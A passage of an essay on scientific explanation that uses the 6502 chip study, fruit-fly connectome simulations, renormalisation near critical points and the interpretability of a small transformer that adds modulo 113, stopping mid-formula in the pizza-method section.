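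Someone who knows only the results of the removals can answer one what-if question, which is whether these games would start without this transistor. If they also know about the carry, they can work out which other programs would fail, and may expect Space Invaders to go wrong later, when it reaches a sum that needs the carry. They also know that a programmer could get Donkey Kong working again by rewriting a few instructions, after which the transistor would no longer be "needed for Donkey Kong". The generalisation about the carry is invariant under such changes of program.

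The explanation also depends on which alternatives are being compared. The console shows Donkey Kong rather than Space Invaders because it has a different program in its memory, since the chip is the same for both. The transistor explains only why Donkey Kong failed on a damaged chip that could still start the other games.

Invariance deals with the Donkey Kong transistors, but the simulation as a whole is a harder case for an interventionist. A user can change any transistor or instruction, run the game and see correctly what the change does. Because a user can answer so many what-if questions with it, the simulation should be an excellent explanation of the chip by the interventionist's standard. Yet the user learns each answer only by running the simulation, much as they would by experimenting on the chip itself, and could collect thousands of answers without noticing that the chip performs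 addition.

This suggests a further condition on explanation, that its variables should appear in generalisations simple enough for a person to use and stable enough to hold when other things change. For a wrong sum, "the carry out of the fourth column" meets this condition, while "the state of transistor 1,204" usually doesn't. The right choice still depends on the question, and for a technician who wants to know why one particular chip is dead, a single broken transistor may be the best answer.

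### What the engineers know

Engineers describe the 6502 as a machine that repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder switches on the arithmetic unit, which adds them and stores the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Engineers know how each module's outputs depend on its inputs, and many could design a different circuit that does the same job. They also know that the purpose of the whole design is to run any program someone puts in its memory.

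Jonas and Kording compare this knowledge with the levels of analysis that David Marr, a British neuroscientist, set out with Tomaso Poggio:

- The *computational* level concerns what problem a system solves. An adder produces the sum of two numbers.
- The *algorithmic* level concerns the steps and the representations it uses. The 6502's adder works on binary digits, column by column, with carries.
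- The *implementation* level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps, here gates and transistors.

The levels are partly independent. A person with a pencil can use the same algorithm as the chip, and another machine could get the same sums by counting upwards one step at a time. Jonas and Kording had perfect data about the implementation, but their methods did not reveal the other two levels. They say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip has them. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* quotes Jonas as saying of the chip that "we understand it on every level", unlike anything in biology.

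The test put the methods at a disadvantage in some ways. Starting a game involves many kinds of computation at once, and Jonas and Kording grant that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that engage only one function, but such tasks are hard to find. Brains are also noisy, highly parallel and evolved, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from a chip to a brain. Still, their results show that these methods can fail even with complete data, which is a problem for the view that neuroscience mainly needs more data.

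### The worm and the fly

A *connectome* is a map of the connections between the neurons in a nervous system. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes a 1986 paper by John White and colleagues as the first to give the complete set of synaptic connections in any animal. The animal was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. According to *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026), researchers traced the neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images. But the map had a large gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which Varshney, Chen and colleagues set out to fill in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011).

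Researchers have had this map for decades but still cannot fully explain what the worm does. Emmons (2024) reports in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* that the circuits behind its behaviour are still incompletely described and that nobody knows what many of its neurons do.

The fruit fly has about 400 times as many neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of an adult female, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million chemical synapses. In June 2026, *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates and colleagues) presented a map that joins a female's brain to her nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A map of the male's whole central nervous system followed in September, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map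 to date.

A connectome resembles the wiring diagram of the 6502 but contains less of what a simulation needs. Every transistor responds to its inputs in a known way, so the diagram was enough to simulate the chip. Neurons differ in how easily they fire, and the number of synapses between two neurons is only a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other. A connectome doesn't include, for example, the rates α and β in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations. Kyllmann and Keesey add that it is a snapshot, so it doesn't show how synapses change with experience. It also leaves out *neuromodulators*, chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. The fly maps lack *gap junctions*, through which current passes directly from one neuron to another.

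These omissions affect predictions. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from the predictions of models based on the anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference comes from chemical signals that travel outside the synapses.

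### Predicting what makes a fly eat

A very simple simulation of the fly's brain has done surprisingly well, given how much is missing. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons and gave them all the same properties. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires if its voltage reaches −45. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each target in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The direction depends on which transmitter an algorithm predicts the neuron releases. The effect then fades within milliseconds. With the published constants, a single spike makes a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses at once, so most neurons need many spikes close together.

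Shiu and colleagues took almost all the constants from earlier work on flies. The exception was the strength of a single synapse, which they set so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9's response to those neurons therefore can't count as a prediction, but most of the other results can.

For their main test, they simulated activating each of 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region. The simulation predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire. They then bred flies in which light activates one of these 106 types, and checked whether the light made the flies extend the proboscis. It did for 10 of the 11 types, and for 4 of the 95 that the simulation had ruled out.

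The simulation was thus right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. That figure makes the simulation look better than it is, because only 14 types extended the proboscis, and answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. A more informative result is that the simulation found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm. Shiu and colleagues report 91% agreement with experiment across all 164 predictions they could test, or 84% without this set of 106.

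Some predictions were new. In the simulation, taste neurons called Ir94e inhibit MN9, though not enough to stop it from firing when the sugar signal is strong. Biologists had thought these neurons attract flies to food. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions.

The simulation also helped explain a puzzling difference between two groups of sensory neurons in the fly's antennae. Both connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, the first group through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The simulation predicted that only the first group would activate this neuron strongly, and recordings from flies agreed. In the simulation, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, and silencing those three lets the second group's signal through. These three neurons are the difference-makers that explain why the first group, but not the second, strongly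 activates the grooming neuron. Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested the silencing in flies, so this explanation is still a hypothesis about the real circuit.

The simulation's errors are informative too. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but does nothing in the simulation. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In the simulation, no neuron fires unless something drives it, so Phantom has nothing to suppress.

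### Is it the wiring?

To check that the wiring mattered, Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections. Sugar then activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas it did so in every simulation with the real connectome. But they had chosen the strength per synapse to make this pathway work with the real wiring, and they kept that value for the shuffled versions.

*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) examines comparisons between real and shuffled wirings. A connectome doesn't determine how excitable its neurons are, so researchers often tune such values until the real wiring performs well and then reuse them for the shuffled wirings. Liu compared this procedure with tuning each wiring separately, both with and without restricting the values to those that agree with independent measurements.

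Some conclusions survived all three procedures. For example, keeping the fly's dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improves learning. Other conclusions reversed, including one about the *mushroom body*, the part of the fly's brain that learns about odours. Its Kenyon cells represent the odours. In simulations, odour memory was more accurate with the real wiring from these cells than with shuffled wiring, by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when Liu tuned each version separately. When Liu allowed only realistic values, it was less accurate with the real wiring, by 0.09. The result depended on which subtype of Kenyon cell was active. At the proportion that brain imaging suggests, the simulation with the real wiring didn't learn at all. Liu attributes this to the model rather than the fly's wiring, because real flies do learn.

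Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the constants from Shiu and colleagues to the female brain and nerve cord without tuning any of them. Of 15 pathways with a known role in behaviour, 7 passed tests the researchers had written down beforehand. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least about 2% of their target's input. Some failures pointed to what the map lacks. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not drive its motor neuron because the map omits gap junctions, through which the two also communicate in a real fly. When the researchers added a connection by hand to stand for these junctions, the pathway worked.

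Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a simulated fly's body and released it among walls and odours. The fly reached 95% of the odour sources, compared with 18% for a rewired network in which each neuron kept its number of connections. However, a rule the researchers had written steered the fly by comparing the odour on its left and right. The network supplied only a score for how attractive the odour was. When the researchers removed the mushroom body, the fly stopped approaching odours, but holding the score at a fixed value restored the approach completely.

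The network's activity was also unrealistic. An odour activated about two thirds of its Kenyon cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. The simulated fly still found its way to the odours, so its success is weak evidence that its internals work like a real fly's.

With enough training, a network's behaviour may reveal very little about its wiring. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes a network with the fly's connections that learns to add numbers such as 38 and 45 when training adjusts the strength of each connection. After the release of the male fly connectome, people posted videos of the connectome playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that many of these projects train a flexible controller on top of the connectome, which makes the connectome "beside the point".

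### Choosing variables in a brain

When Shiu and colleagues silence a neuron and find that the fly no longer extends its proboscis to sugar, the result has the same form as "needed for Donkey Kong". But they were in a better position than the analysts of the chip, because earlier experiments had established which neurons detect sugar and which muscle MN9 moves. They could also vary the task. Three of the cell types that flies need to respond to sugar were also necessary for responding to water. Together, the results suggest that these cells belong to a shared pathway for accepting food and drink, although tests with sugar alone would have made them look specific to sugar.

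Sorting parts by their connections has also worked better in the fly than in the 6502, where it revealed little. Kyllmann and Keesey describe how it divided a type of visual neuron called Dm3 into three subtypes. Each subtype's fibres run along a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid, so a researcher predicted that they help the fly see shapes and edges. Later recordings confirmed this. The eye's regular layout and obvious function gave biologists an idea what to look for, as knowing about adders would have for the chip. It is harder to know what to look for elsewhere in the brain. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's.

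## Fluids and magnets near the critical point: when details make no difference

Neuroscientists still have to find out which variables to use when they describe a brain. The right variables are obvious in an example the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in the 1970s. A board has a square hole and a round hole, each one inch across. A rigid cubic peg, 15/16 of an inch along each edge, goes through the square hole but not the round one.

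The peg's edge is 0.9375 inches long, which leaves a sixteenth of an inch to spare in the square hole. The diagonal of its face is 0.9375 × √2 = 1.33 inches, too long for the round hole. Tilting the peg doesn't help, because a cube's outline has at least the area of one face from any angle. That area is 0.88 square inches here, and the round hole's is only 0.79. A cube 0.7 inches across would pass through both holes. A brass peg of the same size as the wooden one would behave just like it.

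The peg consists of more than 10²³ atoms. Someone with unlimited computing power could use the laws of physics and the positions of every atom in the peg and the board to derive that the peg will not go through the round hole. The derivation would meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, but it would hide the reason for the result, because it treats an atom deep inside the peg in the same way as an atom at a corner. A brass peg would need a new calculation with different atoms and forces, and nothing in the two calculations would show that their results agree because the pegs have the same shape. Putnam thought such a derivation was a terrible explanation, if it was one at all.

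The peg is an easy case because its geometry is familiar. Physicists noticed that very different fluids and magnets behave alike, but took decades to show why.

### One exponent for many substances

As water heats up in a strong sealed container, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour above it denser. At 374°C and about 218 atmospheres, the two densities are equal and the boundary between liquid and vapour disappears. This is water's *critical point*. Carbon dioxide's is at 31°C and about 73 atmospheres.

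Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference between the two densities follows a power law:

ρ_liquid − ρ_vapour ∝ ((T_c − T)/T_c)^β

The *critical exponent* β is about 0.33, so bringing a fluid eight times closer to its critical temperature roughly halves the density difference between its liquid and vapor. In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim plotted density against temperature for neon, methane, carbon monoxide and five other fluids, dividing each fluid's values by its own critical density and temperature. The points fell almost on a single curve.

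Certain magnets follow the same law. Each of their atoms acts as a tiny magnet that can point only up or down. At low temperatures most of the atoms point the same way, and as the material warms towards its critical temperature, the magnetisation falls to zero with an exponent of about 0.33.

*Mean-field theory*, the older approach, replaces the influence of an atom's neighbours with an average over the whole material. If m is the magnetisation on a scale from 0 to 1, this leads to

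m = tanh(mT_c/T)

Near the critical point, m is small, and for small x, tanh x is roughly x − x³/3. Substituting this gives m² ≈ 3(T_c − T)/T_c, so m follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5. Mean-field theory therefore correctly predicts a power law but gets the exponent wrong.

The averaging causes the error because neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up in patches near the critical point, and an atom inside a patch has neighbours that are far from average. The largest patches grow without limit as the temperature approaches T_c. In a fluid, the patches are regions of higher and lower density, and they scatter so much light that the fluid turns milky.

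### Averaging over blocks

Leo Kadanoff suggested in 1966 how to deal with patches of every size, and in 1971 Kenneth Wilson turned the idea into a method of calculation, the *renormalisation group*. Picture the magnet as a three-dimensional grid of arrows that point up or down, with forces that make neighbours tend to agree. The same grid can stand for a fluid if "up" means that a small cell contains a molecule and "down" means that it is empty. The method then has four steps:

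1. Divide the grid into blocks of eight arrows, two along each side. Replace each block with one arrow that points the way most of the eight point, tossing a coin for ties.
2. Shrink the new grid by half, so that its arrows are as close together as the old ones were.
3. Work out what forces between the new arrows would produce the same large-scale pattern.
4. Do the same to the new grid, again and again.

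Each round changes the parameters, and a few grow while the rest shrink towards zero. For these magnets, the relative distance from the critical temperature roughly triples each round, so a magnet 0.1% below T_c becomes one that is 0.3% below, and then 0.9%. An outside magnetic field also grows. The parameters for other details, such as the exact layout of the crystal or the strength of the forces between more distant neighbours, shrink. Even the slowest to shrink falls to about 56% of its size each round, so only 0.3% of it remains after ten rounds.

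At exactly the critical temperature, with no outside field, no parameter grows. The effects of the details disappear, and the parameters settle at a *fixed point*, where another round of renormalization does not change them. Systems that reach the same fixed point form a *universality class*, and physicists call their shared behaviour *universality*.

The exponent comes from how the parameters change close to the fixed point. A block's arrow follows the majority, so it is more likely than a single atom to point in the favoured direction, and each round multiplies the magnetisation by about 1.43. Each round also triples the distance from T_c, so a power law relating the two must have 3^β = 1.43, which gives β = 0.33. Physicists can calculate both factors from the fixed point without measuring any fluid or using the forces in any particular substance, which gives the exponent a quantitative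 motivation that Guggenheim's curve could not provide.

Some properties do change the exponent. If the arrows can point in any direction in space, the exponent is about 0.37. In crystals whose atoms interact almost entirely within flat layers, making the magnet effectively two-dimensional, it is close to 0.125. The forces between molecules don't affect the exponent as long as they act over short distances, but they determine the critical temperature, which is 343 degrees higher for water than for carbon dioxide.

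### Explaining by showing what is irrelevant

A *minimal model* leaves out or distorts almost everything about the systems it stands for, as the grid of arrows does for a fluid. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that such a model explains because we can show separately that the details distinguishing a whole class of systems are irrelevant to their large-scale behavior, so they all behave alike on that scale. They reject the view, held by many philosophers, that the model explains because it shares something with the real system, such as the same causes or mechanism.

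Their main example is a computer model of flowing liquids, in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and scatter by simple rules when they meet. No real liquid is built like this, but when researchers average over many grid points, the particles move through a channel as a real liquid does in slow, smooth flow. They are fastest in the middle, and halfway to the wall they move at three quarters of the maximum speed.

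Batterman and Rice think that pointing out what the model and the liquid have in common leaves three questions open: why the behaviour requires these common features, why the other details don't matter, and why such different systems share the features at all. In the model of a liquid, the common features are that particles affect only what is near them, collisions conserve quantities such as momentum, and the grid is symmetrical enough. Renormalisation is supposed to answer all three questions by showing which features remain after the averaging.

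Lange (2015) raises three objections to Batterman and Rice in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*. First, if the model explains the liquid because both belong to one universality class, then the liquid should equally explain the model, but scientists don't explain simple models by citing messy real systems. This is a version of the flagpole problem. Second, Lange argues that being carried to the same fixed point is itself a feature the model and liquid share, so Batterman and Rice may hold the view they reject. Third, an explanation that cites a symmetry can be complete without explaining why the symmetry exists.

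McKenna (2021) defends Batterman and Rice in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*. On McKenna's reading, they want to explain why many different liquids and a crude model all flow alike. Neither the model nor any one liquid explains the other, so the question of asymmetry does not arise. McKenna adds that without the renormalisation argument, the match between model and liquid might be a coincidence, and we could not justifiably use the model to explain a particular liquid.

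This answers the first objection, but the explanation now comes from the renormalisation argument, and the minimal model is only one more system that the argument covers. Whether the third objection holds depends on the question being asked. Someone who asks why carbon dioxide has an exponent of 0.33 rather than 0.5 can be told that it fills three dimensions and has short-range forces, and doesn't also need to know why other fluids share these features. But explaining why carbon dioxide and xenon have the same exponent does require the argument that their differences stop mattering near the critical point.

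Lange's second objection seems at least half right. Showing that chemistry is irrelevant explains why the exponents are the same, but not why they equal 0.33 rather than, say, 0.5. Explaining the value requires the features that remain after the averaging, such as dimension and symmetry. These are difference-makers in Woodward's sense, because changing either one changes the exponent.

### Strevens's stripping procedure

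Michael Strevens identifies the difference-makers in another way, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He starts with a set of premises about causal influences, as detailed as fundamental physics can make them, from which the event follows. The derivation must run from causes to effects, which rules out deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow. He then removes every premise the derivation doesn't need and weakens the others as far as possible while the event still follows. The premises that remain describe what made a difference to the event.

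For Putnam's peg, the procedure turns the list of atoms into something close to the geometrical explanation. It replaces the positions of the atoms inside the peg with the statement that the peg is rigid. It also replaces the exact width of 0.9375 inches with "more than 0.71 inches and less than one inch", because every cube in that range fits through the square hole but not the round one.

Without a further restriction, the weakening would go too far. Suppose a rock breaks a window. A sonic boom could also have broken it, so the premise "either a rock or a sonic boom hit the window" is weaker than "a rock hit the window" but still enough to derive the damage. Strevens excludes this premise by requiring *cohesion*, which means that the processes a premise covers must be close neighbours in terms of fundamental physics. A throw with a slightly heavier rock is a close neighbour of the original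 throw, but a sonic boom is not.

Universality is a problem for Strevens's requirement that the systems covered by an explanation be close in fundamental physics. Renormalisation looks like a mathematical version of his procedure, since it starts with detailed forces and discards those that make no difference. But it gives one explanation for xenon, water and a magnet, and the molecules of a fluid are not obviously close to the spins in a crystal. Strevens could count systems as close if they share a dimension and a symmetry. That would save the requirement in this case, but "close in fundamental physics" would then mean "alike in whatever turns out to matter", and it is hard to see what the requirement would add.

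Strevens has another way to handle very different systems. Biologists use the same pair of equations for lions hunting zebras and for spiders catching flies. Strevens allows them to treat the hunting as a black box, part of a *framework* that they take for granted in the explanation. The cohesion requirement then doesn't apply to what is in the box, though opening it would deepen the explanation. Potochnik (2011), in *Explanation and Understanding*, disagrees and argues that frameworks improve explanations.

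The critical exponent gives some support to both Potochnik and Strevens. Adding details about the forces between xenon atoms doesn't further explain why xenon's exponent is 0.33, which favours Potochnik. But physicists could establish this only by considering what the forces might be and showing that the differences die out. Strevens's requirement also reflects a reasonable worry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. When very different systems obey one stable generalisation, people want to know why rather than accept it as a coincidence.

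Philosophers also disagree about whether the result is a causal explanation. Robert Batterman and Alexander Reutlinger say it isn't. Strevens would presumably reply that a causal explanation is still causal after some of its causal information is removed. An interventionist's answer depends largely on whether anyone could change the factors that remain. Replacing an ordinary crystal with a layered one comes fairly close to changing a magnet's dimension, although it usually changes the chemistry too.

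### The case for detail

Elliott Sober defended lower-level explanations in 1999, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three of his reasons. First, adding lower-level detail never spoils an explanation, and critics can at worst say that it "explains too much". Second, the lower-level parts produce the higher-level result. Third, physics is *causally complete*, meaning that it can in principle cite a full set of causes for any particular event, which no other science can do. Sober grants that people may find other explanations more illuminating, but he thinks illumination is "to some degree in the eye of the beholder", whereas completeness is objective.

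Sober is right that atoms stop the peg. The ones near its corners push against the ones at the rim of the hole, and a full account of them omits no cause. But such an account covers one event at a time and doesn't show what a range of events has in common. Sober's example of smoking and lung cancer illustrates this. He regards the separate carcinogens in smoke as the deeper explanation, but each carcinogen makes a difference to only some cases. Smoking makes a difference to most of them, so doctors who want to prevent lung cancer try to stop people from smoking.

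Mechanists need to say where an explanation may stop. They can describe a gas by its pressure and temperature, by the statistics of its moving molecules, or by the exact forces between those molecules. Most mechanists prefer the second description to the first because the first leaves out the mechanism. They don't demand the third, even though the exact forces have some effect on the gas. In 2020, Craver and David Kaplan looked for a standard of completeness that would justify stopping at the second. They ask only for more of the details that are relevant to the contrast in the question, that is, to why one thing happened rather than another.

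To explain why carbon dioxide's critical temperature is 31°C rather than 374°C, we have to include the forces between its molecules. We only need to know that those forces have a short range to explain why its critical exponent is 0.33 rather than 0.5. So Craver and Batterman could agree about which details to leave out of each explanation.

Craver, Levy, and Batterman and Rice differ over why an explanation can leave out detail. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies ever holding that more detail is always better, and says that people omit details for legitimate practical reasons. Levy goes further in defending abstraction in the Hodgkin-Huxley model, because he thinks some details don't belong in the answer to a given question. Batterman and Rice think the main part of the explanation is the proof that the details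 don't matter.

### Do what-if questions favour atoms?

Interventionists measure an explanation's depth by how many what-if questions it answers, which seems to support Sober. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this measure makes higher-level explanations "uniformly impoverished". An explanation in terms of atoms mentions more of the factors the result depends on, so it should always answer more questions.

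Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, makes a similar criticism and holds that other sciences can sometimes explain more deeply than fundamental physics. For example, the ideal gas law would still be true in a world where molecules obeyed Newtonian rather than quantum mechanics. Weslake considers the gas law a deeper explanation than one from quantum mechanics because it applies to a wider range of possible systems.

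Woodward had earlier tried to justify some higher-level explanations by requiring causes to be *proportional*, meaning neither too specific nor too general for their effects. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at red targets and pecks at a scarlet one. "The target was red" explains the peck better than "the target was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too.

Franklin-Hall replies that the requirement, as Woodward stated it, doesn't favour either level. Suppose a car crashes on a bend at 50 miles per hour, and would crash at any speed above 30 but not at 20. "It was going 50 rather than 20" meets the requirement as well as "it was going more than 30" does. A stricter version requires the cause to cover every way the effect could happen, but then the preferred explanation would be "the target was red, or someone tickled the pigeon, or someone stimulated its brain",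 which tells us almost nothing.

Replying to both critics in *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) accepts that the earlier wording was inadequate. He answers the pigeon example by noting that an experimenter can change the target's colour without tickling the pigeon, and can block the effect of colour with a blindfold while tickling still works. The three causes therefore belong in three separate variables, because a single combined variable cannot show what would happen if only one of them changed.

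Woodward also counts only explanations that someone can produce. In the 1950s Richard Feynman said he didn't understand why some materials become superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance. He had helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave, and superconductivity presumably follows from that theory in principle. But he lacked an account of which factors superconductivity depends on. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later supplied one and won a Nobel Prize for it.

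This point alone might suggest that people use higher-level explanations only because they can't manage the calculations. Woodward's main answer is that the world sometimes makes the lower-level details unnecessary. Let E be the explanandum, X a few coarse variables and Y a much larger number of detailed ones. The variables Y are *conditionally irrelevant* to E, given X, if three things are true:

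- Interventions on X can change E.
- Interventions on Y can change E.
- Once X is fixed, no further change in Y that is consistent with that value of X changes E.

For the peg, X is its size, shape and rigidity, and Y is the positions of its atoms. As long as X stays the same, rearranging the atoms makes no difference to whether the peg fits the round hole. Moving atoms can make it fit if that changes X, for instance if someone planes the peg down to 0.7 inches. In the 6502 chip, X is the carry between two columns of a sum. Once the carry's value is fixed, the higher columns come out the same whichever transistors produced it.

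Conditional irrelevance weakens Franklin-Hall's argument, because it means that an atomic explanation contains many more variables but no more information about what the explanandum depends on. Woodward claims only that the higher-level explanation is "no worse", even if someone could produce the atomic one. He is unconvinced by Weslake's reason for calling it better, which is that it also applies in other possible worlds. The gas law might hold in an imaginary world where little men push molecules around, but that possibility adds nothing to what the law explains in ours.

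Putnam would have wanted more than a tie. A tie seems right, though, if the person with the atomic explanation also knows that only the peg's size, shape and rigidity matter, because that person has the geometrical explanation plus a lot of surplus detail. Someone who has only the list and the derivation doesn't know this and, like a user of the 6502 simulation, would have to work out the result of each change separately.

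Complete conditional irrelevance is probably rare, and Woodward allows for weaker forms. Almost every arrangement of molecules that fits a gas's temperature, pressure and volume leads to the same large-scale behaviour, but a few don't. The details matter only gradually less as a fluid approaches its critical point, so a fluid several degrees below T_c can depart measurably from the simple power law.

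Sometimes no small set of coarse variables is enough to explain a system's behaviour. But the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff point out that if large-scale behaviour always depended on small-scale details, engineers would have to model the quarks in a bulldozer. Psychology may be an intermediate case. Woodward thinks that fundamental physics is unlikely to improve an explanation of someone's behaviour, but that facts about neurons probably matter even once the psychological facts are fixed. If so, psychology and neurobiology together will explain behaviour better than psychology alone.

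## A small neural network that adds: rival accounts of the same weights

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each *neuron* multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds the results. In a common design, it passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 turns inputs of 5 and 3 into 2, and inputs of 3 and 5 into 0. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly, many thousands of times, until the outputs match the training examples, so nobody chooses the final values. One much-studied network, which adds pairs of whole numbers, has about 227,000 weights, and anyone can download and print them.

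### Do the printed weights explain an output?

In *What Is Interpretability?* (2021), Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argue that familiar accounts of explanation apply to neural networks as they do to anything else. On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, for instance, the output follows from the weights and inputs, which serve as the particular conditions, and the rules of the network's arithmetic, which serve as the laws. A derivation with 227,000 numbers is much harder to understand than one with two, but Erasmus and colleagues hold that a complex explanation is still an explanation. Making it easier to understand is a separate task, which they call interpretation.

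The philosopher Andrés Páez replies that this is either trivial or false. On one reading of the dilemma, the claim is trivial if any correct derivation counts as an explanation, because every program then explains all its outputs just by running. It is false if an explanation has to let someone understand what the output depends on, because the printed weights don't do that.

Erasmus and colleagues seem right that length alone doesn't make an explanation bad. But the printout doesn't show which weights matter for which outputs, or why. Its owner has to rerun the network to find out what each change does, like the user of the simulated microprocessor. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines interpretation so that any part of a network is an interpretation of itself, but adds that this interpretation is not very useful.

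Stefan Buijsman asks whether a network is better treated as a piece of mathematics than as a system of causes. Its weights define a function, and it is a mathematical fact that this function gives a certain output for certain inputs. But we can often derive one of the inputs from the output and the other input, so, as with the flagpole, we still need a reason to say that the inputs explain the output and not the reverse.

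Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat computation as causal. They see a program as more than a function because you can fix one of its variables and see what follows. The direction then comes from how the network runs, because changing an input changes the later layers but not vice versa. This seems the better way to explain why a network gave a particular output. Buijsman's suggestion fits other questions, such as why no network without a middle layer can compute certain functions, whatever its weights.

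*Mechanistic interpretability* is the search for the mechanisms by which a trained model works. Its researchers can record every neuron and change any of them, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. They still have to decide what the model's parts are, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists this among the field's open problems.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, to add *modulo* 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and you subtract 113 from any sum of 113 or more, so 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too. They looked for its method in the weights.

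A clock shows the idea with 12 numbers instead of 113. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. And 8 + 6 is indeed 2 modulo 12. The network stores each number as a point on a circle, with the cosine and sine of its angle as coordinates. Two trigonometric identities give the coordinates for the sum of two angles x and y:

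cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of 6 are (−1, 0). The first identity gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.87, which are the coordinates of 2.

The network then scores every possible answer. An answer at angle z gets

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

This is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for an answer one hour off, and −1 for the hour directly opposite.

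With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. The network instead uses five circles. Consecutive numbers are 14 places apart on the first circle and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart on the others. On the first circle, 60 is at place 49 and 70 is at place 76. These places add up to 125, which is place 12 after a full turn, and the right answer, 17, is at place 12. An answer that is off by 8 also scores 0.998 on this circle. But if all five circles count equally, that answer totals only 1.4, while the right answer totals 5 and an answer that is off by 1 totals about −2.

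To check this reading, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its *loss*, which is lower when the network gives right answers a higher probability. In 433 of the 512 neurons in its main layer, a formula made of sines and cosines for a single circle accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss a lot, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they blocked the ten signals that carry the cosines and sines for the five circles, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

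The circle formulas also say what each part contributes, which the removals on the microprocessor did not.

The reading also helped explain a sudden improvement during training. The network memorised its training pairs early on but kept getting other pairs wrong until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it quickly learned to answer them, a pattern researchers call *grokking*. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they could look for the circle method in earlier versions of the network. They found that the method had been growing since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came later, while training was removing the memorised answers.

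### The clock and the pizza

Later in 2023, *The Clock and the Pizza*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, reported that similar networks could add in a different way. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and called Nanda's method the clock. The clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which a transformer can do through *attention*, the part that controls how much each input counts. They also trained a version with constant attention, which can only add the coordinates, and called its method the pizza.

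The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers and doubles its angle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2. The midpoint of 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1, and doubling that also gives 2. The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are farther apart, so the score for an answer at angle z has an extra factor:

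|cos((x − y)/2)| cos(x + y − z)

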